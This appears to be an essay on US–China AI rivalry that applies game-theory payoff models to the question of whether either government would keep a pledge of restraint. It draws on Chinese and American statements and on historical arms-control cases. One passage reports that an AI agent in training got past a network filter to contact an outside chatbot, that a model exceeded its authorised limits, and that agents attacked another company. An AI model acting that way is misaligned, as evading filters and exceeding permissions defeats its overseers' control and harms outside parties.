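A low T isn't enough to make Beijing a willing partner. If Chinese leaders doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence, they have less to gain from racing to build one, but they also have less to fear. An extension of Roussel and colleagues' model shows how that doubt could affect a pledge. In this example, two equally capable countries think losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). All four of Beijing's payoffs from the race are multiplied by the probability it gives to superintelligence being possible. Keeping the pledge also lowers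 Beijing's payoff by 0.02, a fiftieth of the value of a safe win, because its companies have to give up useful models. The table shows how much confidence in Washington Beijing would need.

| Chance that Beijing gives superintelligence | Confidence needed if the pledge costs nothing else | Confidence needed if it also costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 54% |
| 50% | 48% | 60% |
| 25% | 48% | 72% |
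| 10% | 48% | No level is enough |

In the bottom row, a small economic cost makes Beijing a defecting type. This Beijing fears an uncontrolled superintelligence as much as the Beijing in the top row does, but it doesn't expect to face one. If the pledge has no other downside, these doubts don't change how much confidence it needs.

The payoff from mutual restraint (R) therefore depends heavily on what the pledge forbids. Beijing would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence if it has no plans to build it. A cap on the training of all advanced models would be harder to accept, because it could slow the adoption of AI that Chinese leaders want for the economy and could preserve America's lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence of interest in cooperation includes the work on an AI law, the new safety association and the governance proposals. These support talks and perhaps shared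 safety standards, but none shows that Beijing would accept a cap.

The evidence on a mutual race (P) is mixed. Xi has told his own officials that AI brings unprecedented risks, and Chinese guidance names loss of control as one of them. That counts against the belief that Beijing sees talk of such risks as a Western preoccupation. But none of these texts compares the danger with the value of winning, so we can't tell from them whether Beijing fears disaster enough to keep a pledge it could gain by breaking.

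No published Chinese document shows whether Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to a lead held by China alone. That preference would distinguish an assurance type from a defecting one. Without that evidence, the Commission assumed that a government seeking global leadership would cheat, and some of its critics have assumed that one focused on manufacturing wouldn't. The critics describe what Beijing was doing up to mid-2026 more accurately, but they have little more evidence than the Commission about how it would treat a pledge.

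## How does Beijing read Washington's AI aims, and is it right?

Chinese officials have much more to read about Washington's AI aims than American officials have about Beijing's, because American presidents, legislators and company founders explain their aims in public, though they often contradict each other. Chinese officials mostly say that the United States wants to keep China behind. Chinese scholars and technologists offer other explanations, which attribute different payoffs to Washington.

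### Containment

Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. The Chinese government had already made a military version of this complaint in its 2019 defence white paper, accusing the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology. Cai and colleagues report that China regards American advances in AI weapons as an effort to contain its rise, though they also propose ways for the two countries to compete and cooperate at once.

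Chinese officials apply the same explanation to American warnings about AI. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told other countries that they never benefit from partnerships with authoritarian regimes. China's Foreign Ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and stretching the concept of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*.

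A sharper exchange came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to slow down and the US government to keep denying China the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing hegemony in AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

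ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarises an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper under the party's People's Daily. The editorial said that under the plan, America would first choke China's development to widen its lead, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

An American government with that plan would value a one-sided lead (T) above mutual restraint (R). The Commerce Ministry has gone further and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". A government that wanted a monopoly and expected to win one might prefer even a mutual race (P) to mutual restraint. The game would then be deadlock, and Beijing's only reason to negotiate would be to gain time.

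Some of this may be for show, since China wants advanced chips and its officials have reason to call the controls aggressive whatever they privately think. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in an essay published the same day as Amodei's. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which endangered China's critical infrastructure. He also wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen's worry is mainly about S, the payoff from holding back while the rival doesn't, and an assurance type could feel it as strongly as a defecting type.

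### Safety as a sales pitch

The Chinese belief more damaging to an AI pledge is that Americans who warn of catastrophe don't mean it. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted to protect his company from fast-improving Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong short-term reasons to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reprinted both remarks. A Chinese commentary translated by the newsletter Sinocism set Amodei's grand predictions beside reports that Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, would tell investors its potential market exceeds $30 trillion.

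Many American critics make the same accusation. The companies do profit from seeming powerful, but that doesn't show that their fears are insincere.

Chinese observers often doubt that Americans' stated beliefs about AI are their real motives, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). At a machine learning conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese man who has worked around AI for years that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he prefers democracy to authoritarianism and expects AI to multiply national power. The man was baffled and asked if there was really nothing else to it. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and opinion polls to explain American behaviour and expect to find a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. They therefore tend to miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and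 how much they fight among themselves. Her evidence is mostly conversations and online posts, so it can't show how common the error is among officials.

If officials do share that view, they will underestimate C, the harm Americans expect from losing control of a superintelligence. In the earlier example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, Washington underestimated C for Beijing in the same way, and so mistook an assurance type for a defecting one.

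Other Chinese writers accept that Americans have convictions but dislike those convictions. One, writing in Beijing Cultural Review, a journal influential among Chinese intellectuals, describes an American push for export controls against China, deregulation at home and an "accelerationist" path that disregards the welfare of humanity. Jeffrey Ding, who published a translation of the essay in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, found some of its comparisons crude and has written elsewhere that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. Li Ruixiang of Xiamen University argues in the same journal that American AI giants have become almost sovereign bodies with influence across public policy, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* (2026). If he is right, estimating Washington's payoffs means estimating what a handful of companies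 want.

Chinese engineers, who know their American counterparts best, have become angrier than the analysts. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported the post and that a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically. Liu expects the technology he works on to make his own skills obsolete, but wrote that other companies would build it anyway if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Aschenbrenner used much the same argument to say that the US should race.

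### "Super intelligence" as a project and as a phrase

The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI seems to have prompted little detailed comment from well-known Chinese strategists. The closest reading comes from the political economist Di Dongsheng, who says in *China's AI Strategy* that the United States is seeking "the singularity", usually understood as the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and fears that China will get there first. This attributes a high T and a very low S to Washington. Di wants China to respond with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He therefore sees the contest as one for customers, although he believes Washington sees it as one for supremacy.

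In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, and likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, a comparison the Commission had used for a different project. A Chinese analyst who had read the Commission's report could easily mistake this science program for the start of a state race to AGI.

Trump's new name for AI could have caused a similar confusion. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's State Council published an almost identical text about a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, which Beijing neither confirmed nor denied, according to Mint. Xinhua still used "AI" two months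 later, when it reported that Xi had asked Trump in Shenzhen to help keep the technology under human control (carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence". A listener who took him literally would have concluded that the United States already had a superintelligence. Beijing has declined to use the phrase in its own statements, which was probably wise.

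### Chinese writers who see room for agreement

Xiao Qian is more hopeful about governments in writing for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy than in the interview about Amodei. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race leads officials to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. A malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated attack. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and suggests smaller steps, such as exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises in responding to system failures, and work on shared terminology. Xiao's view is close to the assurance reading, in which both governments would prefer restraint but neither trusts the other enough.

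Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, doubts that anyone can infer Washington's preferences from its documents. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, he says that many Chinese scholars find strategy papers under Trump useful but incomplete, because the president's instincts, a crisis or the prospect of a bargain can quickly change policy. If he is right, Washington's T and R may change from month to month, which leaves room for a deal, though perhaps not a lasting one.

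China has learned to deal with this uncertainty by not fulfilling its side of a promise all at once, former Chinese diplomat Shen Weizhong said in remarks reported by Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Partial compliance reduces what Beijing loses if Washington turns tougher, but Americans who see China deliver only a fraction of what it promised could take it as proof of bad faith.

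### How far American conduct supports the suspicion

Chinese officials have evidence that Washington wants a lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in the most advanced chips and should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Some Western analysts also call the policy containment, as Beijing does. Transformer describes Biden's approach as a containment strategy, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls American policy an arms race "defined by denial and containment".

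The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". It proposes stricter enforcement of chip controls, sales of complete American AI systems to allies, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also calls for more research on how to control AI systems, and tests of frontier models for security risks. A government can want all of this and still be an assurance type, but the plan offers China nothing in return for restraint.

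Trump has been blunter. In September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", and later that month he said America would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent has warned that "nothing else will matter" if China takes the lead. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already written that the new dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

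Export controls are weaker evidence than these statements, because governments with very different payoffs would impose them. A defecting type would use them to get ahead. An assurance type that feared being cheated would also want them, since a rival without good chips can't do much in secret. Transformer reports that worry about the arrival of AGI was part of Biden's motive. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is a defecting type, and is certain that such a type would restrict chips. If Beijing thinks an assurance type would do so 80% of the time, the controls should raise its suspicion only to 35%. If it thinks the figure is 20%, its suspicion should rise to 68%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, Beijing should break a pledge once its suspicion passes one-third, which happens even with the smaller rise.

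American officials have also weakened the case for the containment reading by allowing chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. A government trying to cripple Chinese AI would be unlikely to allow this, but one trying to make China dependent might. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and Bessent thinks this is because they are trying to build their own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

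Policy tightened again in November 2026, when the administration moved to close loopholes in its chip controls. The new rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Beijing could see the date as a calculated insult, but the timing may have had another cause, so a single rule may reveal little about Washington's aims.

### Would a longer American lead help?

The best quotations in support of the containment reading come from Amodei's writings. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in powerful AI by moving quickly and blocking rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China stays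 level and authoritarian governments shape AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for holding such beliefs with unfounded confidence. Then, in his September essay, Amodei wrote that his proposals could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to The Korea Times by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting Chinese access to computing power.

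An extension of Roussel and colleagues' model, with the same settings as before (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), gives part of an answer. The table shows how large C must be before each country would keep a pledge to build with full care, if it trusted the other to do the same.

| America's chance of winning if both act alike | America keeps the pledge if C is above | China keeps the pledge if C is above |
|---|---|---|
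| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 88% | 0 | 3.56 |

A longer lead makes America less tempted to cheat, because it would probably win a careful race anyway, so in this model Global Times has no reason to expect a country further ahead to be a less reliable partner. But a longer lead makes China, which is behind, more tempted. If C = 3 for both countries, each would keep the pledge when America's chance of winning is 50% or 73%, if it trusted the other to do the same. At 88%, China would break the pledge whatever it expected America to do.

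Amodei could reply that pressure would bring China to the table, or that a breach by a country far behind would do little harm. The model leaves out bargaining, so it can't test the first reply. It also leaves out resentment, which seems a real drawback, judging by Liu Shengyu's readers.

### How far American conduct supports restraint

Some American companies paused training or shelved releases in 2026, and lost time by doing so. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model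 that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier training for several weeks.

Neither company made its pause conditional on what Chinese laboratories did, so for a few weeks both accepted something like S. This is hard to explain if their fear is only marketing, since a company that only wanted to look powerful could issue warnings and keep training. But OpenAI also had other motives, because its agents had just attacked another company and it needed to protect its reputation and limit its legal liability. A pause of a few weeks after an accident is also weak evidence of whether a firm would accept limits for years.

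Along with the request in his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its own employees have, according to the text of his announcement in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). He called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan, which is how an assurance type would describe it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access.

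Employees of the AI companies asked for restraint in an open letter. They don't decide what their companies build, let alone what Washington does, but they know the systems well and gain little by angering their employers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, gave up more than they did. He left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. Zhang writes that the resignation frightened many Americans, while Chinese observers remained sceptical. The resignation was some of the better evidence those observers had that the fear of AI is sincere.

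The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. It came three days after Trump ruled out brakes on AI. The Associated Press reported that he and the heads of six technology companies had agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still prevent some accidents, but as reported it doesn't limit what the companies may build, so a government determined to win the race could sign it without giving anything up.

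### Which Americans speak for Washington?

China's Commerce Ministry treated Anthropic as a spokesman for American policy, even though the company and the government had clashed. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove safety restrictions on military use of its models, and a few days later Trump barred the company from federal contracts. At least some people in China noticed the conflict. One Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* thought that idealists like Anthropic were bound to end up "crushed under the wheels of power". But the company and the government agree about China. On the day of the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale, and in September the FBI and two other agencies made a similar charge.

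The ministry was therefore wrong about whose policy the essay represented but mostly right about its aim. Trump shares Amodei's wish for a longer lead but rejects his slowdown. A Chinese reader who treats the two men as partners in one plan will assume that the slowdown is a trick and miss a real disagreement, which Amodei might one day win.

Members of Congress have called for new AI rules after warnings from Anthropic researchers, which would bring more restraint at home. They have also pushed for tougher measures against China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a House committee recommended restricting investment in Chinese aerospace, and a senator proposed ending China's normal trade status. The executive branch is divided too. Bessent voiced differences between his Treasury and Lutnick's department over chip controls, then played them down in November.

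Beijing could doubt a pledge for these reasons even if it suspected nobody of planning to cheat. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that the president will honour the pledge, a 90% chance that Congress won't undermine it, and an 80% chance that every major company will obey. If these chances are independent, the chance that the pledge survives is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, Beijing needs a 67% chance to justify keeping its own side of the agreement, so it would do better to break it, even though each group of Americans would probably have complied. The calculation is pessimistic, because one company's breach would hurt China less than a national decision to race, but it shows why rules that bind companies matter to a foreign government as well as to Americans.

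Elections make the problem worse. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, but Trump must leave in January 2029, so Xi could reasonably hear this as a promise that lasts a little over two years.

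### What the record supports about T, R and P

Beijing has good evidence that Washington's T is high. Officials under both Biden and Trump sought the longest lead they could get, and Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner. Americans have no evidence this firm on whether Chinese leaders want to reach superintelligence first. But Chinese officials probably mistake some American fear for ambition. When Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, or Bessent says nothing else would matter, they are describing how bad it would be to fall behind. That is evidence of a low S, and a country with a low S may build a lead without wanting to exploit it.

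The evidence about R differs by pledge. Washington seems to give up little by keeping humans in charge of major military operations, and Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". For limits on AI development, R looks low under this president. In September he was refusing a call for a slowdown that would have started with American companies, so his refusals don't show how he would respond to a limit that also bound China and that inspectors could verify. But his words in Shenzhen would apply to that limit too. If he meant them, Washington is in deadlock over it, and Beijing is right to expect no agreement on it while he is in office.

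Americans disagree most about P. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to manage, so he seems to see little danger in a race. Some of the people building it fear the danger enough to have stopped work, at least for a while. If the White House came to share their view, Washington's P and T would both fall, and officials in Beijing who had dismissed the warnings as marketing would be slow to notice.

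## What if the suspicion is correct?

Some rivals do prefer to cheat, and a government that attributes every hostile act to fear will eventually trust one of them. On present evidence, neither Washington nor Beijing can rule out that the other is such a rival. China has a clear interest in getting ahead in military AI, and Trump sounded in Shenzhen like a leader who prefers a race to any limit. Advice that assumes both governments are acting out of fear could do harm if one of them is acting out of ambition.

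### When concessions encourage a rival

Jervis's 1976 book contrasts two ways a government can cause a conflict it wants to avoid. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on the book, traces both to a false belief that a policy will make the rival behave better.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects it to back down, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and more hostile. The government decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, so two sides with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions and expects the rival to be satisfied, but the rival concludes that threats work and makes more of them. When the government finally stands firm, the rival mistakenly doubts its resolve and goes too far.

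Germany in the 1930s is the standard case for the deterrence model. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. After he occupied Prague the following March, Britain promised to defend Poland, but Hitler doubted the promise. In August 1939 he told his generals that his enemies were little worms whom he had seen at Munich, and he invaded Poland on 1 September.

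Munich was a concession, whereas an AI pledge would bind both sides. A closer parallel is the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, in which Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of British tonnage. German shipyards would have needed years to build that much, so the limit barely constrained Hitler at first. Germany also cheated on individual ships, declaring the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and building it at more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. A sceptic could expect the same of a country short of advanced chips, which might accept a limit it couldn't yet reach and abandon it once it had enough chips to reach it.

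The MIT handout lists conditions that favour one model or the other. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only testing whether others have understood its aims. Threats are more dangerous against an aggressor that believes it has been wronged. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when it can use what it gains to take more. The Sudetenland met the last condition because it contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Advanced chips meet it too, since a country can use them to train AI models that speed up further research. A shared method for testing AI models adds much less to either side's power, so Washington could share the method and refuse to sell the chips without being inconsistent.

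A rival may be both ambitious and afraid. Jervis, writing in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, gives the example of Japan, which tried to dominate Asia in the 1930s partly because its leaders thought they needed economic self-sufficiency to be safe. The motive made little difference to the countries it invaded. So even if an American analyst is right that Beijing's drive for AI comes from a fear of foreign domination, that doesn't show Beijing would keep a pledge.

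### Whether intentions can be known

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can count its rivals' weapons but can't observe their leaders' intentions. A rival with peaceful aims today may also have different ones in ten years. Since no higher authority would rescue a state that guessed wrong, Mearsheimer thinks great powers have to assume the worst and gather as much power as they can.

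Rosato (2015) defended this view in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* against scholars who think states can learn enough about each other to cooperate. He concluded that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably indicates its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm.

Rosato's argument would lead a government to race against a rival that may well be peaceful, because it can't be confident that the rival is. This is different from saying that Beijing means to cheat. International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief based on his article, accepts that such precautions set off spirals that may end in arms races, crises or even war. Rosato and Jervis therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether governments could do anything to avoid it.

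Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*. In earlier books, Glaser and Kydd had each argued that a state needs only enough confidence in its rival's motives to make cooperation the better choice. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, that means two-thirds confidence. They also thought a state could learn about a rival's motives from its conduct, because a peaceful state will sometimes make sacrifices that a greedy one wouldn't. Glaser added that arming is not a safe default, since it can frighten a peaceful rival into arming as well.

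Their reply seems right about certainty. Every government acts on uncertain estimates, and one that refuses to estimate its rival's motives still has to decide whether to sign. But Rosato could accept the trust threshold and still argue that no evidence will ever raise a careful government's trust above it. That argument depends on the quality of the evidence, so it may hold for some pledges and not for others.

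In his later book, according to the publisher's summary, Rosato finds that great powers mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage even in periods known for trust, including the British-American rapprochement around 1900 and the end of the Cold War. Yet as the Cold War was ending, the superpowers reached agreements such as the 1987 missile treaty, under which each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. If mistrust persisted throughout, governments can sometimes make a bargain without trusting each other's aims, provided they can detect cheating in time to respond.

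The possibility of change is harder to answer. Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing is an assurance type, but sees a 5% chance each year that Beijing will stop being one, perhaps because a new leader takes over. Without fresh evidence, Washington's confidence falls to 70% after five years and to 66% after six, just below the two thirds it needs. Washington could review its position each year if it could leave the pledge quickly. But if the pledge required it to close laboratories and disperse their staff, it would have to consider before signing whether Beijing would still be an assurance type in the seventh year.

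A rival may also behave differently without wanting anything new. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, responded to an article that found continuity in China's aims. They argued that Beijing's tolerance for risk had grown with its capabilities even if its goals hadn't changed. In the notation used here, T can rise because a breach has become more likely to succeed.

### Races that one side wanted

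Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that someone who sees two states in conflict should consider deadlock before asking why they failed to act on a common interest, because they may not have one. Oye was following a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner and applying advice given to medical students, who learn to think of a horse before a zebra when they hear hoofbeats.

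Oye's advice to suspect deadlock first corrects a bias in the field. Game theorists have written far more about the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt than about deadlock, because deadlock's obvious outcome leaves them little to solve. But the advice depends on deadlock being common, and Oye doesn't count how many rivalries were deadlocks. A government that assumes deadlock also has no reason to negotiate, so it loses one way of finding out that it was wrong.

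Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, studied arms races of the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war. They analysed each side's preferences separately and then combined them, which allows for a race between two states with different preferences. A sustained race requires only that each side would rather race than be the only one to hold back (P above S). This is true of a state in deadlock and also of an assurance type facing a state in deadlock.

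Suppose Washington has the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, while Beijing is in deadlock. Both race, and Washington gets 2. It would also get 2 if both were assurance types who raced because they misjudged each other. Reassurance might then have raised Washington's payoff to 4, but with Beijing in deadlock, any attempt at it would be wasted or exploited.

Downs and colleagues compared three ways a state can slow a race. It can hold back on its own, bargain tacitly by adjusting its conduct to its rival's, or negotiate. They examined how each strategy fares under different preferences and four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, acts that are hard to interpret, and governments that don't fully control their own officials and forces. Misrepresentation matters most to the sceptics' case, because a state in deadlock may still want talks, which can slow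 a hopeful rival or impress the public.

The disarmament talks of the 1950s may have been a case in which one side didn't want an agreement. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the negotiations failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concluded from declassified American documents that Washington had not favoured an agreement at the time. On his account, scholars who explained the failure as a prisoner's dilemma wrongly assumed that both sides wanted a deal.

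Part of Evangelista's evidence was a June 1955 memorandum from the US defense secretary to President Eisenhower, which American officials did not release in full until July 1989. A Soviet analyst who suspected in 1955 that the Americans were insincere would have been right, but could not have proved it for 34 years. The case supports Rosato's pessimism about reading intentions. It also shows that Washington may be the side concealing a preference for a race, as Chinese officials now say it is.

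### What each mistake costs

Knowing that both errors are possible doesn't tell a government which to risk. Suppose Washington can move first, keeping the pledge where Beijing can see it. An assurance type will then keep it too, while a defecting type will break it. If Washington breaks the pledge, both types will do the same. Let q be the chance that Beijing is a defecting type. Keeping the pledge is the better choice when

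(1 − q)R + qS > P

which rearranges to

q < (R − P) / (R − S)

With R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the limit is one half, compared with one third when both governments choose at once. Washington loses 2 whether it wrongly trusts or wrongly suspects, so it should act on whichever type is more likely.

Sceptics have good reason to object to S = 0. If Beijing could secretly build a superintelligence and use it to disarm the United States, misplaced trust would be a catastrophe that no later American response could undo. States often cooperate because cheats expect punishment in the next round. Oye explains that this applies to annual military budgets, where one year's choice leaves the next year's options much as they were, but a surprise attack changes those options, so it is closer to a game played once. A decisive lead in AI would be similar, which makes the prospect of later punishment a weaker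 reason for optimism.

Those who fear loss of control object to P = 2 instead, because a race might end in disaster for both sides. The table subtracts 22 points for a catastrophe of either kind, which is arbitrary but large compared with the ordinary payoffs.

| What Washington believes | R | P | S | Largest doubt at which it should keep the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe is possible | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
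| A secret Chinese lead would be decisive, and racing would prevent it | 4 | 2 | −22 | 8% |
| A Chinese lead would be decisive, and China would win half of all races | 4 | −9 | −22 | 50% |
| Any race leads to loss of control, whether one side races or both | 4 | −20 | −22 | 92% |
| A secret lead would be decisive, racing would prevent it, and any race leads to loss of control | 4 | −20 | −44 | 50% |

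The second row is the sceptics' best argument. An American president who was 90% sure of Beijing's good faith should still race, because racing could prevent a disaster in the remaining 10% of cases. This race can happen without any error about Beijing's payoffs. If Beijing is in fact an assurance type, both countries lose a bargain they wanted, but the president has still made the better choice given what he knew.

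His reasoning depends on racing actually offering protection. In the third row the two countries are evenly matched, so Washington loses half of its races and the same catastrophe takes 11 points off P. The limit returns to one half, and would stay there however terrible defeat was. If Washington expected to win nine races in ten, the limit would be 16%. The argument for racing out of suspicion is therefore much stronger for a country confident of winning. These figures leave out the prize for winning, which would raise P and lower the limit further.

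Loss of control has the opposite effect. In the fourth row, Washington should keep the pledge even if it thinks Beijing will probably break it, because joining the race would add only a little to the harm Beijing's breach will do anyway. A second racer might make disaster more likely by forcing both sides to hurry, which would give Washington even more reason to hold back. In the last row, the two fears cancel out.

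The same beliefs also affect how likely Beijing is to cheat. If both governments think a lead would be decisive, Beijing is more likely to cheat, and its cheating would do Washington the most harm. If both fear losing control of AI, Beijing is more likely to comply, and Washington needs less confidence in its compliance to accept a pledge. Two American officials who agree about everything China has said and done could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pledge because they disagree about the technology.

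### The promise to stop commercial hacking

China and the United States have already tried one pledge of this kind. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes, and it gave neither side inspection rights.

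Washington had applied pressure beforehand. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies. Obama authorised sanctions for cyber theft in April 2015, and in the weeks before the summit the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use them.

Early evidence on Chinese conduct was mixed. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, beginning the next day. But another firm, FireEye, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) about 90% fewer break-ins than two years earlier. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise.

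American agencies later reported both a fall in Chinese hacking and a breach of the agreement. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center said in July 2018 that Chinese hacking continued, but at much lower volumes than before the agreement. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said the activity had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China was now well outside the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, to hack companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The alleged campaign began around 2014 and continued after the agreement. China denied the charges.

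Analysts who think China complied, at least for a while, rely on the fall in the volume of hacking. But that fall began in 2014, so a promise made in September 2015 can't explain it. The American indictments could explain it, and so could changes inside China. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which may have curbed officers who were hacking for private profit.

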